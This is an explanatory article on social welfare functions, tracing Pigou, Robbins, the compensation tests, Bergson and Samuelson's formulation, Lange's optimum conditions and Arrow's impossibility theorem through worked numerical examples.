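# Social welfare functions: how economics and ethics compare distributions of welfare across people

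## What is a social welfare function, and what question does it answer?

A social welfare function is a rule that combines the welfare of each person in a society into one ranking, or one number, for the society as a whole. Economists use these functions to design income taxes, measure the harm inequality does and evaluate public projects. Moral philosophers use them to spell out what utilitarianism and its rivals recommend. The American economist Abram Bergson proposed the idea in 1938, during a dispute about whether economists could justifiably call a policy an improvement when it left some people worse off.

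When Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, in 1846, people who bought bread gained and landowners lost. The least controversial test for a change like this is the Pareto principle, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. Under this principle, a change is an improvement if it makes some people better off and nobody worse off, and two states are equally good if each person is equally well off in both. Repeal meets neither condition, so the principle does not rank Britain with the Corn Laws against Britain without them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, this is the usual outcome, because most changes in public policy hurt some groups for the benefit of others.

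### Three people and three states

An allocation is a full description of who gets what. A person's utility is a number representing how well off that person is in a given allocation. Some economists have also used the word for how strongly a person wants something. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), the English economist Arthur Pigou objected that people can want things that then fail to satisfy them, and he reserved "utility" for the satisfaction. A utility vector lists every person's utility in one allocation, such as (4, 7, 10) for three people.

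The information in utility numbers depends on whether utility is ordinal or cardinal. Ordinal utility shows only which option a person ranks higher, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 for three jobs mean the same as scores of 1, 50 and 51. With cardinal utility, the differences between scores also have meaning, so one gain can be larger than another. Neither kind by itself links one person's scale to another's. That requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one person is better off, or gains more, than another. Nineteenth-century utilitarians assumed that utility was both cardinal and comparable between people. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* describes their view of utility as something like weight, which anyone could in principle measure, compare between people and add up.

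Now suppose a small society has three members, Rosa, Sam and Tess, and three possible states. Welfare functions can also be used to compare states that differ in who is born or how many people there are, but those comparisons raise separate problems, so the population stays fixed throughout.

| State | Rosa | Sam | Tess | Total | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 14 | 24 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 21 | 4 |
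| C | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 | 6 |

From A to B, Rosa gains 3, Sam loses 2 and Tess loses 4. From B to C, Rosa gains 2, Sam loses 1 and Tess loses 4. Every pair of states has a gainer and a loser, so the Pareto principle doesn't rank any pair.

Two distributions are not equally good just because the principle does not rank them. If they were, A and C would be equally good. So would C and (1, 9, 15), which the principle also leaves unranked, and A would then be exactly as good as (1, 9, 15). But (1, 9, 15) is A with one extra unit for Tess and no loss to anyone, which is an improvement under the principle. Ranking A against C therefore requires some further judgement.

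A social welfare function supplies that judgement. The utilitarian function adds up the utilities, ranking A first, B next and C last. Maximin ranks states by the worst-off person and gives the opposite order. Both respect the Pareto principle in the sense that neither ranks a state lower because somebody gained and nobody lost. Maximin does not always register the gain, however, and ranks A and (1, 9, 15) equally. Its refinement, leximin, fixes this by comparing the next worst-off person when there is a tie. The utilitarian function and maximin disagree about how to weigh Rosa's gain against Sam's and Tess's losses.

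Both rankings also depend on reading the three columns on one scale. If Rosa's numbers are multiplied by ten, her own preferences among the states stay the same. But the totals become 33, 57 and 72, so C now has the highest total. The lowest figures become 9, 7 and 6, so A now ranks first under maximin. Somebody has to decide which scale for Rosa can properly be compared with Sam's and Tess's, and much of the history of the subject is an argument about who could decide that, and on what authority.

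### Pigou's sum and Robbins's objection

Pigou argued in *The Economics of Welfare* that anything which increases the real income of the poor will in general increase economic welfare, provided that it does not shrink national income. His argument starts from diminishing utility, the idea that the more income a person has, the less pressing the wants that an extra pound will satisfy. Moving income from a rich man to a poor man "of similar temperament" therefore satisfies more intense wants at the expense of less intense ones, which must raise total satisfaction. Pigou added that part of what the rich enjoy is being richer than other people, and that they keep this part if they all lose income together. By his estimate, the richest ninth of the British population had received nearly half of national income before the First World War, so the room for improvement was large.

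The phrase about temperament is the weak point. Pigou admitted that if the rich were inherently better at turning income into satisfaction, the case for transfers would be seriously doubtful. He replied that such differences mostly come from upbringing, and that poor people who kept a higher income would in time develop the tastes to enjoy it. This is a fair answer to acquired differences, but it doesn't address inborn ones.

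The British economist Lionel Robbins (1932) argued that the law of diminishing utility describes how one person ranks different uses of goods and gives no basis for comparing two people. If two economists disagree about whether a man prefers one good to another at certain prices, they can ask him or watch what he buys. But if they disagree about whether he gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than his neighbour gets from £2,000, then in Robbins's view no question or experiment can settle it. Even a blood test would measure only their blood, not their satisfaction. Robbins then imagined a visitor from another civilisation who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. Others could call the claim hateful, but nobody could show it to be true or false.

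Robbins was willing to assume, for purposes such as public finance, that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, though readers have often taken him to mean that economists should never compare people's welfare. He even thought that societies which assume unequal capacities are unstable. He objected to presenting the assumption of equal capacity as science, because it is a value judgement. In a short 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of his disagreement with other economists "very slender". He added that even if somebody invented a meter for satisfaction, proof that a policy raises the total would not show that anyone ought to adopt it, because that conclusion also needs an ethical premise.

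The economist Yew-Kwang Ng does not accept the objection. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, he argues that such comparisons are defensible in common sense, in concept and in practice, and that questions of distribution cannot be answered without them. Robbins takes a similar view on that last point. Robbins's argument establishes that the comparisons have a different status from facts about prices, but it leaves open whether some are much better supported than others.

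### The compensation tests

In the 1930s, though, many economists drew the stricter lesson and tried to do without comparisons of welfare between people. But in 1938 Roy Harrod pointed out that even the repeal of the Corn Laws, which most economists thought an obvious success, counts as a gain to the whole community only if one treats the people it affected as equal in some sense. The encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics* dates the "new welfare economics", somewhat arbitrarily, from Nicholas Kaldor's short reply, published the following year.

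Kaldor asked whether the winners could compensate the losers. Suppose cheaper bread is worth £100 to the people who buy it, and repeal costs the landowners £60. The buyers could pay the landowners £60 to make up their loss and still be £40 better off. Repeal therefore counts as an improvement, and nobody has had to compare a landowner's satisfaction with a labourer's. The payment does not have to happen. Kaldor thought that whether the landowners should receive it was a political question on which economists had no special standing.

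Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, built this into a general programme. He compared judging an economy by the preferences of all its members to taking a temperature with a great many thermometers that work on different principles. He said that an investigator who substitutes a thermometer of his own is acting as a prophet or social reformer. Averaging the readings, as Pigou did, requires weights, and Hicks saw no reason to prefer any one set, including equal weights. He proposed instead to look for reorganisations that would leave a net advantage after the losers were fully compensated, and to call the economy's organisation optimal when no such reorganisation remained. Hicks acknowledged that there are indefinitely many optima, which differ in how they distribute wealth, and that his method does not choose between them.

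Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the test also has a logical fault, because it can approve a change and then approve reversing it. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman gave an example with two people and two goods, which Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012) present in order to answer it in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis*. Suppose Adam and Eve would each rather have one unit of wheat and one of cotton than two units of either. Before a project, Adam has two units of wheat and Eve has one of cotton. After it, Adam has one unit of wheat and Eve has two of cotton.

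The project passes the test. Afterwards, Eve could give Adam one unit of cotton. She would still have the one unit of cotton she started with, and he would have one unit of each good, which he prefers to his original two units of wheat. But undoing the project also passes. Once it is undone, Adam could give Eve one unit of wheat. He would still have one unit of wheat, as he did after the project, and she would have one unit of each good, which she prefers to two units of cotton. By this test, each state is therefore better than the other.

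Scitovsky proposed fixing the test by requiring that a change pass it and the reverse change fail it. This removes the contradiction, but the resulting judgements can still be intransitive, meaning that Y can rank above X, and Z above Y, without Z ranking above X. The American economist Paul Samuelson went further in 1950, as Feldman recounts, arguing that one situation is better than another only if, for every way of sharing out what was available in the old one, the new one could make everybody better off. This criterion is consistent, but very few real policies will meet it.

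How serious the logical problem is may depend on how one runs the test. Just and colleagues think reversals hardly matter in practice. They show that with unchanged technology, a reversal requires an inferior good, one that people want less of as they get richer. When technology changes, it requires a new technology that is better at producing some combinations of goods and worse at others. Neither is typical of the projects that governments evaluate. Feldman is more pessimistic about the version of the test that adds up gains and losses in money. When a policy shifts relative prices, that sum can be positive both for adopting the policy and for undoing it, and he thinks this is what usually happens.

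The compensation test has a separate moral problem. If the winners do compensate the losers, everyone ends up at least as well off as before, and the Pareto principle is enough to approve the change. If they don't, the landowners, or a poor family living beside a new motorway, are worse off, and it is hard to see why a payment they never received should make up for that. The test also favours the rich, because they can offer more and may ask for more. Suppose a commuter would pay £1,000 for the time the motorway saves him, and the family would accept the noise for £300. The road passes the test, but it would fail if a wealthy family lived there instead and wanted £3,000 for the same noise.

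A defender can coherently reply that the test measures only efficiency and leaves distribution to politicians, but that doesn't answer the original question of whether the change made things better. Hicks was uncomfortable with separating efficiency from distribution. He observed that reforms without compensation had left "a roll of victims", and he wanted economists to consider each reform together with some scheme of compensation, and to count any production that would be lost through the scheme.

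### Bergson's proposal

In *A Reformulation of Certain Aspects of Welfare Economics*, published under his birth surname as Burk (1938), Bergson had already proposed writing the value judgement down as a function, rather than looking for a test that involves no value judgement. He then worked out which conditions an economy must satisfy to score as high as possible on that function. In *Abram Bergson*, a memoir of his friend, Samuelson credits the paper with showing how to separate ethical judgements from testable claims about the world, a problem he thought Robbins had handled inadequately. Samuelson also complained that non-specialists later mistook Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting rules for a proof that no such function could exist.

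The function is usually written W(U₁, …, Uₙ), where U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities of the n people. Whether ordinal preferences alone can supply those utilities was long disputed. For Rosa, Sam and Tess, Pigou's view becomes W = U₁ + U₂ + U₃, which ranks state A first. Someone who cares only about the worst-off person sets W equal to the smallest of the three utilities and ranks C first. Someone who multiplies the utilities together gets 126 for A, 280 for B and 216 for C, and so ranks B first. Each of them has made a judgement that Robbins would call normative, and writing it as a function lets others see it and object. An economist can work out what any of the three functions implies for taxes or tariffs without sharing the judgement behind it. Samuelson called this "a legitimate exercise of economic analysis" in 1947, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

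## What did Bergson and Samuelson define, and did it need cardinal utility?

The functions that ranked states A, B and C for Rosa, Sam and Tess all started from lists of utilities. Bergson's "economic welfare function", E, instead assigns a number directly to each allocation x, which records what every person consumes and how much work each of them does. E(x) can be higher than E(y) for any reason. A teetotaller who thinks wine is bad for people can write down an E that falls with every bottle people drink, whatever the drinkers think. Samuelson stressed that Bergson's functions allow for ethical codes that impose duties on people.

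Samuelson restated the idea in chapter VIII of his *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), where he wrote that E "need only be ordinally defined", meaning that only the order of its values matters. Bergson had not said this explicitly, but Fleurbaey and Mongin point out in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated* (2005) that his results already depended only on that order, because an allocation that maximises E also maximises any increasing transform of E.

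So far the function has almost no content. In *Social Welfare Function*, the only lesson Pattanaik draws from the idea in this general form is that saying anything specific about social welfare requires explicit value judgements.

### From allocations to utilities

About halfway through his article, Bergson introduced the judgement that people's own preferences should count. Samuelson called this "individualism", and it amounts to the Pareto principle. One part of that principle, Pareto indifference, holds that two allocations are equally good if each person is equally well off in both. This lets E be a function of utilities.

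To see why, give each person i a utility function Uᵢ that ranks allocations as that person does, and take any utility vector, say (4, 7, 10). Many allocations may produce it, since Sam might like ten loaves and no wine exactly as much as six loaves and two bottles. By Pareto indifference, all of these allocations have the same value of E. One can therefore define W(4, 7, 10) as that shared value, without having to choose which allocation to look at. Doing this for every vector that some allocation produces gives a function W such that

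E(x) = W(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x)).

Conversely, if E has this form, it must give the same number to any two allocations with the same utilities, which is Pareto indifference. The teetotaller's E ranks Sam's ten loaves above his six loaves and two bottles, even though both give the same utility vector. W would need two values at that point, so this E does not have the form.

The version in most textbooks adds two assumptions. The first is that E rises whenever one person becomes better off and nobody is harmed, so W increases with each person's utility. The second is that people care only about their own consumption and work, without envy or sympathy, so each Uᵢ depends only on person i's part of the allocation. Bergson and Samuelson usually made both assumptions. They started from E and treated W and the utilities as a convenient way of writing it.

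### The conditions for a best allocation

A welfare optimum is the allocation with the highest W among those that resources and technology allow. The economist Oscar Lange (1942) gave a short derivation of the conditions such an allocation must meet.

Suppose an economy produces bread and wine. Let MUᵢ be the marginal utility of a good to person i, the utility that one more unit adds. Let Wᵢ be the amount by which social welfare, W, rises when person i's utility rises by one unit. One more loaf for person i then adds Wᵢ × MUᵢ(bread) to W.

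Suppose also that the economy can bake two more loaves by making one bottle fewer. At an optimum, swapping one of person i's bottles for two loaves cannot raise W, and neither can the opposite swap, so

Wᵢ × MUᵢ(wine) = 2 × Wᵢ × MUᵢ(bread).

Wᵢ appears on both sides and cancels, so each person must value one more bottle at exactly two loaves. If Rosa would give up three loaves for a bottle, the economy could bake two fewer loaves for her and make her the bottle, and she would be better off without making anyone else worse off.

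Because Wᵢ cancels, this efficiency condition is the same for every W that increases with each person's utility. A utilitarian accepts it, and so does someone who gives the poor ten times the weight of the rich. According to *Welfare Economics*, Bergson's derivation showed that schools that differed mainly over the ideal distribution agreed on most of these marginal conditions. His 1938 article names groups of conditions after the economists behind them, such as Abba Lerner, Pareto and the Cambridge school of Marshall and Pigou.

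Efficiency doesn't settle who gets what. Lange thought that the efficiency conditions contained all the propositions in Pigou's book except those about the distribution of income. They show when the poor man's utility can rise no further without lowering the rich man's, but the level at which one holds the rich man's utility is arbitrary. To choose that level, one needs W. At an optimum, moving a loaf from Sam to Rosa, or from Rosa to Sam, cannot raise W, so

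W_Rosa × MU_Rosa(bread) = W_Sam × MU_Sam(bread).

Lange called each side of this equation the "marginal social significance" of bread in that person's hands. Here the weights do not cancel, because they belong to different people. When everyone buys goods at the same prices, the condition becomes that an extra pound must have the same social value whoever receives it.

### Two people and 125 loaves

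Suppose Rosa and Sam have 125 loaves to share and nothing else. Rosa's utility is the square root of the number of loaves she gets, and Sam's is twice the square root of the number he gets. We assume for now that these utilities are comparable.

The utility possibility frontier gives the highest utility Sam can have for each level of Rosa's. On a graph with Rosa's utility on the horizontal axis and Sam's on the vertical, it is a curve that bows outwards from (0, 22.4), where Sam has all the bread, to (11.2, 0), where Rosa does. It passes through (5, 20), (7.9, 15.8) and (10, 10). Points below the curve are possible but wasteful. For example, (5, 10) takes only 50 loaves. Any W that increases with both utilities has its best point on the frontier.

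A social indifference curve joins the utility vectors that W ranks as equally good. The best allocation lies where the frontier touches the highest such curve it can reach, and the position of that point depends on the shape of the curves:

- If W is the sum of utilities, the curves are straight lines that fall one for one. The highest line the frontier reaches is the one with a total of 25, which it touches at (5, 20). Rosa gets 25 loaves and Sam gets 100.
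- If W is the product, the curves bend in towards the origin, and the best point is (7.9, 15.8), an equal split of the bread.
- If W is the smaller of the two utilities, the curves are L-shaped. The best point is (10, 10), with 100 loaves for Rosa and 25 for Sam.

For the sum, the distributional condition holds when Rosa has 25 loaves and Sam has 100, since one more loaf would give each of them about 0.1 units of utility. Sam gains as much as Rosa despite having more bread because any amount of bread gives him twice the utility it would give her.

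An allocation on the frontier is not always better than one below it. If Rosa has all 125 loaves, nothing is wasted and total welfare is 11.2. The wasteful allocation (5, 10) has a total of 15, so a utilitarian prefers it. Samuelson argued more generally that Pareto's conditions are necessary for an ethical optimum but not sufficient.

### Changing the numbers and keeping the ranking

The example so far treats √ and 2√ as measured utilities, but Bergson and Samuelson held that no measurement was needed. Any utility numbers that rank Sam's options as he does work equally well, provided that W is adjusted whenever the numbers change. In a passage of *Foundations* that Fleurbaey and Mongin quote, Samuelson wrote that one should simply alter the form of W "so as to leave all social decisions invariant".

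Suppose the ethical judgement is the ranking that the sum produced, which puts 25 loaves for Rosa and 100 for Sam first. We can replace Sam's utility U with V = U² ÷ 100. V rises whenever U does, so it describes Sam's preferences just as well.

| Loaves (Rosa, Sam) | Rosa's U | Sam's U | U + U | Sam's V | U + V | U + 10√V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 100 | 5 | 20 | 25 | 4 | 9 | 25 |
| 62.5, 62.5 | 7.9 | 15.8 | 23.7 | 2.5 | 10.4 | 23.7 |
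| 100, 25 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 11 | 20 |

Still adding the two numbers gives the opposite ranking, and the best allocation is now the one that gives Sam 25 loaves. But since V = U² ÷ 100, U = 10√V, so rewriting W as Rosa's utility plus 10√V gives every allocation its old score. In general, if each new utility is an increasing function ψᵢ of the old one, the new W undoes each ψᵢ and then applies the old W, which leaves E unchanged.

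The distributional condition also holds on the new scale. On the original scale, one more loaf at the best allocation adds about 0.1 to Sam's utility, and each unit of his utility has a weight of 1. On the new scale, the loaf adds about 0.04 to V, and each unit of V has a weight of 2.5, so the product is still about 0.1. Lange proved this for any increasing transform and concluded that neither individual utilities nor social valuations need be measurable.

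But the two factors mean nothing separately, which is a problem for an argument in the same paper. Lange supposed that the marginal utility of income falls in the same way for everybody, and that society attaches the same significance to each individual. Together these premises imply that everyone should have the same income, counting leisure, safety and prestige as income. But each premise is about one factor alone, and both fail if we rescale Sam's utility but not Rosa's. The case for equal incomes therefore needs utility numbers that are comparable between people, which an ordinal function doesn't supply. Lange admitted that no procedure could establish how different people's marginal utilities compare. He offered the premises as hypotheses for checking whether a society's actual incomes fit the equality it professes.

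Under the ordinal reading, whether W adds or multiplies utilities is also a matter of notation. If we replace each person's utility U with e^U, the product of the new numbers ranks every allocation exactly as the sum of the old ones did. So it makes sense to call someone a utilitarian because of the formula they use only if the utility numbers have a meaning independent of W.

### Comparisons without measured utility

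Bergson and Samuelson therefore appear to have used neither cardinal utility nor comparisons of one person's utility with another's, yet both also wrote that comparisons between people were unavoidable. Samuelson wrote in 1947 that "without interpersonal comparisons of utility" one cannot decide which efficient allocation is best, although he had argued earlier in the same book that a science of welfare does not need measurable utility. Bergson wrote in 1954 that the objection had always been to the claim that one could make such comparisons without ethical premises, not to the comparisons themselves.

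Fleurbaey and Mongin think the contradiction disappears if people are compared by something other than utility. One can judge that Rosa should have more than Sam by looking at their wealth, what they consume, or the indifference curves they are on. An indifference curve joins the bundles of goods that a person likes equally. In 1938 Bergson compared people's wealth at fixed prices. In 1954 he suggested using ethical premises to pair each household's indifference curves with those of every other household. In a 1977 example, Samuelson picked one reference bundle on each curve and compared those bundles.

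Fleurbaey and Mongin work out a function of this kind. For each person, it finds the fraction of society's total stock of goods that the person would like exactly as much as what they have. It then ranks allocations by the smallest of these fractions. If Rosa likes her bundle as much as 30 per cent of the stock, and Sam likes his as much as 45 per cent, the allocation scores 0.30. Finding these fractions requires only each person's preferences among bundles, yet the function does not simply follow one person's preferences, and swapping the names changes nothing. So such functions do not need cardinal utility, at least as a matter of logic.

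It is less clear how much this avoids. Once somebody has paired each of Rosa's curves with one of Sam's, they can give both curves in a pair the same number, and those numbers then behave like utility levels on a common scale. The ordinalists changed where the scale comes from. It expresses an ethical decision about whose position counts as equal to whose, and nobody has to claim that it measures satisfaction. That would have met Robbins's objection to presenting such decisions as science.

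The texts don't always support this reading. Samuelson also described an ethical observer choosing between the "levels of satisfactions" of different individuals, which sounds much more like comparing utility. Bergson's only objection to the Cambridge practice of adding up satisfactions was that the concept of social welfare could not be purely factual, and he gave no ethical argument against the practice. Fleurbaey and Mongin conclude that the two men worked with two definitions at once, a strictly ordinal E and a looser W(U₁, …, Uₙ) that is compatible with any view about what the utilities mean.

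### The textbook version

The looser definition prevailed, and by Fleurbaey and Mongin's account the shift seems to have happened already in J. de V. Graaff's *Theoretical Welfare Economics* (1957), which Samuelson regarded as authoritative. In their 1980 textbook, Angus Deaton and John Muellbauer assumed that utilities are fully comparable. They called it "not very useful" to describe the functions as defined over ordinal utilities, because the social choice changes when the utility scale does. That is true if W stays fixed, as the U + V column of the table shows, but Samuelson would have replied that W should change with the utility scale.

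The textbook version has practical advantages. With comparable utilities, an economist can state a W once, apply it to any population, and let its shape express the ethics. The ordinal version needs a new W whenever anyone's utility numbers change, and it cannot express some ordinary reasons for preferring one distribution to another. Pattanaik gives the example of two people who split 100 units, moving from 98 and 2 to 97 and 3. Most people who favour the move would say that the richer person is still better off, or that the poorer one gains more than the richer one loses. An ordinal function can rank the second split higher, but someone using only ordinal utilities cannot give either reason.

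Most later work on inequality, taxation and public projects uses the textbook sense, in which W is a fixed function of utilities that are comparable between people. Anyone who uses W this way has to justify the comparisons, and how much comparability a given W requires became a separate subject of study.

### Was the function empty?

Samuelson wrote in 1947 that "any possible opinion is admissible" as the source of a welfare function. Fleurbaey and Mongin, who defend Bergson and Samuelson on most other points, consider this a serious weakness. In their view, the function was useless for policy decisions because only the Pareto principle restricted its shape. An official deciding whether to raise the tax on bread would learn that the answer depends on W, but not which W to use. Fleurbaey and Mongin think later theories of fair division, including rules like the one based on fractions of the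 stock, can fill this gap.

Samuelson saw the economist's job as showing what different ethical premises imply, so he did not regard the openness as a fault. *Individualism and Ethics* (Backhouse, Baujard and Nishizawa, 2021) connects this view to his teacher Frank Knight. It adds that Samuelson attached great importance to ethical judgements that went beyond individual welfare, even though he built much of the standard theory on the Pareto principle. In *Bergsonian welfare economics* (1981), Samuelson recalled that before 1938 he knew all the relevant literature but could not make coherent sense of it, and that Bergson's article came "like a flash of lightning".

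The complaint and the defence are compatible. A framework that allows every ethical opinion gives no basis for choosing among them, but it can stop people from presenting a distributional judgement as a finding about efficiency, as users of the compensation tests tended to do. It also imposes some constraints, since every increasing W rules out waste, and anyone who states a W has to accept what it implies for taxes as well as for wages.

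Bergson and Lange differed on whose opinion W should express. According to Pattanaik, Bergson meant W to reflect one individual's judgement of what is good for society. Lange assigned the valuation to a public body such as Congress. He added that in a democracy the valuation would have to reflect the majority's values, which assumes that the majority has a single consistent ranking.

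## Did Arrow's theorem rule such functions out?

Lange's assumption that a majority has one consistent ranking can fail with only three voters. Suppose Rosa ranks disarmament first, cold war second and hot war third. Sam ranks cold war first, hot war second and disarmament third, and Tess ranks hot war first, disarmament second and cold war third. Two of the three prefer disarmament to cold war, two prefer cold war to hot war, and two prefer hot war to disarmament. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century. In 1950 Arrow used the same three policies in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* to ask whether any other way of combining people's preferences does better.

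Arrow proved that no rule for combining individual rankings into a social ranking can meet all of a few conditions that look mild. In the book that followed, *Social Choice and Individual Values*, he drew a conclusion for welfare economics that was argued over for decades: "we cannot construct a Bergson social welfare function" (quoted in Fleurbaey and Mongin).

### Two things with one name

Arrow also used the term "social welfare function", but for a different kind of object from Bergson's. Bergson's E takes an allocation and returns a number, with people's tastes held fixed. Arrow's rule, f, takes a profile, which is a list of rankings (R₁, …, Rₙ), one for each person, and returns a ranking R for society. If Sam's tastes change, a follower of Bergson writes down a new E, whereas Arrow's f must already specify the social ranking for the new profile.

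Arrow described his rule as a method of choosing which function of Bergson's type to apply. He didn't think this formal difference mattered much, because Bergson's approach would also assign a social ranking to each set of individual rankings. Arrow also let the individual rankings express people's values, such as a belief in equality, whereas Bergson used their tastes for their own consumption.

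### The theorem and why it holds

The notation x Rᵢ y means that person i thinks state x is at least as good as state y, and x Pᵢ y means that i strictly prefers x. R and P without a subscript stand for society's ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the five conditions in their now-standard form.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever preferences people have. | f(R₁, …, Rₙ) exists for every list of n rankings. |
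| Social ordering | The result is a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. | x R y or y R x; and if x R y and y R z, then x R z. |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers one state to another, so does society. | If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If no one's ranking of two states changes, society's ranking of them doesn't change either. | If Rᵢ and Rᵢ′ agree on x and y for every i, then R and R′ agree on x and y. |
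| Non-dictatorship | Nobody's strict preferences always prevail. | There is no person d such that x P_d y implies x P y for all x and y in every profile. |

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three states. His 1950 list was slightly different, and he derived weak Pareto from other conditions.

The proof is short for two people. Suppose that Rosa prefers x to y, Sam prefers y to x, and society ranks x at least as high as y. If society instead ranks y higher, the same argument works with the two people and the two states swapped. Now add a third state, z, and let Rosa's order be x, y, z and Sam's y, z, x. Society ranks x at least as high as y by assumption and y above z by weak Pareto, so it must rank x above z, even though Sam prefers z to x. By independence, society must therefore rank x above z whenever Rosa prefers x to z and Sam prefers z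 to x, wherever they place y.

Rosa now gets her way on one pair, and the same argument extends this to others. Let her order be y, x, z and Sam's z, y, x. Society ranks y above x by weak Pareto and x above z because Rosa gets her way on that pair, so it ranks y above z, again against Sam's wishes. Repeating the step covers every pair, and a similar step covers cases where Sam is indifferent, so Rosa is a dictator. Each step relies on independence to extend a result for one profile to every profile with the same preferences over that pair.

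Economists often assume that people care only about their own consumption and always want more, which rules out many preference profiles. Arrow argued that this doesn't avoid his impossibility result. Suppose two people share ten units each of two goods, and the first person gets (5, 1), (4, 2) or (3, 3), with the rest going to the second. No option gives either person more of both goods than another does, so people who always want more could still rank the three in any order. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin, full proofs for economic settings didn't come until the 1980s.

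### Does fixing people's preferences avoid the problem?

The first defence of Bergson's function was that it needs only the preferences people actually have. In a 1952 review of Arrow's book, the economist Ian Little granted that a change in tastes may call for a new social ranking, but saw no reason why the new ranking should bear any particular relation to the old one. He wrote that we would have "a new world and a new order". In 1954 Bergson also denied that the theorem applied to welfare economics.

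Samuelson argued in 1967 that Arrow's rule must deal with every possible profile of individual rankings, whereas Bergson needed just one: "It could be any one, but it is only one." With three states there are 13 possible rankings, counting ties, so three people can have 13³ = 2,197 different profiles. Samuelson considered the theorem a contribution to "mathematical politics".

The Indian economist Amartya Sen used that sentence to argue against him in 1977. If the profile could be any one of the 2,197, there must be a Bergson function for each, and a list of all those functions is a rule of Arrow's kind. Arrow made a similar point in 1983. The remaining dispute is whether society's rankings in different profiles should be consistent with each other, as independence requires. Little's remark is still a good objection to that condition, but the number of profiles was, as Fleurbaey and Mongin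 put it, "a red herring".

### The single-profile theorems

In 1976, Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, and independently Robert Parks, responded to Samuelson by proving versions of the theorem for a single fixed profile. Independence compares one profile with another, so it places no restriction on a single profile. They replaced it with neutrality: if everyone's preferences between x and y match their preferences between z and w, society must rank x against y in the same way as z against w. They also assumed that the profile is varied enough to contain every possible pattern of preferences over three states. Neutrality and weak Pareto then imply that society always shares one particular person's strict preferences.

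Samuelson's 1977 reply included a diagram showing how quickly this follows. With Rosa's utility on the horizontal axis and Sam's on the vertical, we can start from the point (5, 5). The numbers record only who prefers what.

- Weak Pareto puts every point above and to the right, such as (7, 8), higher than (5, 5), and every point below and to the left, such as (3, 2), lower.
- The points (8, 4) and (6, 1) lie below and to the right. Rosa prefers both to (5, 5), and Sam prefers (5, 5) to both, so neutrality requires society to treat them alike. They can't both tie with (5, 5), because they would then tie with each other, and both people prefer (8, 4) to (6, 1). So society ranks both above (5, 5) or both below.
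- Suppose it ranks them above. Now take (2, 9), above and to the left. Rosa prefers (5, 5) to it and Sam prefers it to (5, 5), which is the same pattern again, so society must rank (5, 5) above (2, 9).

Society's ranking matches Rosa's in every region of the diagram. It would even rank (5.01, 0) above (5, 5). If it had ranked the points in the second step below (5, 5), Sam would have been the dictator.

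Samuelson objected that neutrality comes very close to assuming the conclusion. He imagined an observer dividing 100 chocolates between two people, the first of whom has them all. If giving one of her chocolates to the second person is an improvement, then by neutrality so is giving him all 100, since the same person gains and the same person loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with rich Peter and poor Paul. Under neutrality, society can approve of taking from Peter to give to Paul only if it would also approve with Peter poor and Paul rich. Robert Pollak, who produced the cleanest version of the single-profile theorem, also found neutrality unacceptable here. He observed that if some jurors can elect a foreman against the opposition of the others, neutrality would let the same jurors convict the defendant against that opposition.

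After the chocolate example, Kemp and Ng stopped defending neutrality as reasonable and claimed that it merely expresses the idea that only individual rankings count. Parks had relied on a similar idea, assuming that if W uses only people's preferences, its ranking of utility vectors must stay the same when each person's utilities are rescaled separately. The sum fails this test, because multiplying Rosa's numbers by ten reversed the order of the totals for states A, B and C. But Samuelson said to change W whenever the utility numbers change, here by dividing Rosa's new numbers by ten before adding. Parks kept W fixed, so his axiom excludes the kind of function he meant to test.

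### A function without a dictator

The reference-bundle function that Fleurbaey and Mongin describe shows that such functions exist. For each person, it finds the fraction of society's goods that they would like as much as their own bundle. The allocation's score is the smallest of these fractions. Suppose Rosa and Sam share 10 loaves and 10 bottles of wine. Rosa likes a bottle as much as a loaf, and Sam likes a bottle as much as three loaves.

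Allocation K, one of four in the table, gives Sam six bottles and no bread, which is worth 18 loaves to him. A bundle of 4.5 loaves and 4.5 bottles, or 45 per cent of the stock, is also worth 18 loaves to him, so his fraction is 0.45. Rosa gets ten loaves and four bottles, which she likes as much as seven of each, so her fraction is 0.70. The allocation scores 0.45, the smaller of the two fractions.

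| Allocation | Rosa (loaves, bottles) | Sam (loaves, bottles) | Rosa's fraction | Sam's fraction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| K | 10, 4 | 0, 6 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| L | 8, 0 | 2, 10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| M | 10, 2 | 0, 8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The fractions come from preferences alone, so if someone squares Sam's utility numbers or takes their logarithms, his fractions don't change.

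Neither person is a dictator, since M scores higher than K even though Rosa prefers K, and higher than L even though Sam prefers L. These comparisons also show that the function violates neutrality. In each pair, Rosa prefers the allocation that gives her more and Sam prefers the other, yet the function ranks Sam's preferred allocation higher in the first pair and Rosa's higher in the second.

M is also egalitarian-equivalent, a term Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler used in 1978. An allocation is egalitarian-equivalent if giving everyone the same bundle could leave each person exactly as satisfied as the allocation does. Here that bundle is six loaves and six bottles. No division of the stock scores higher than M's 0.60, so M is also efficient. The equal split, J, is egalitarian-equivalent too, but it makes no use of the two people's different tastes, and both prefer M.

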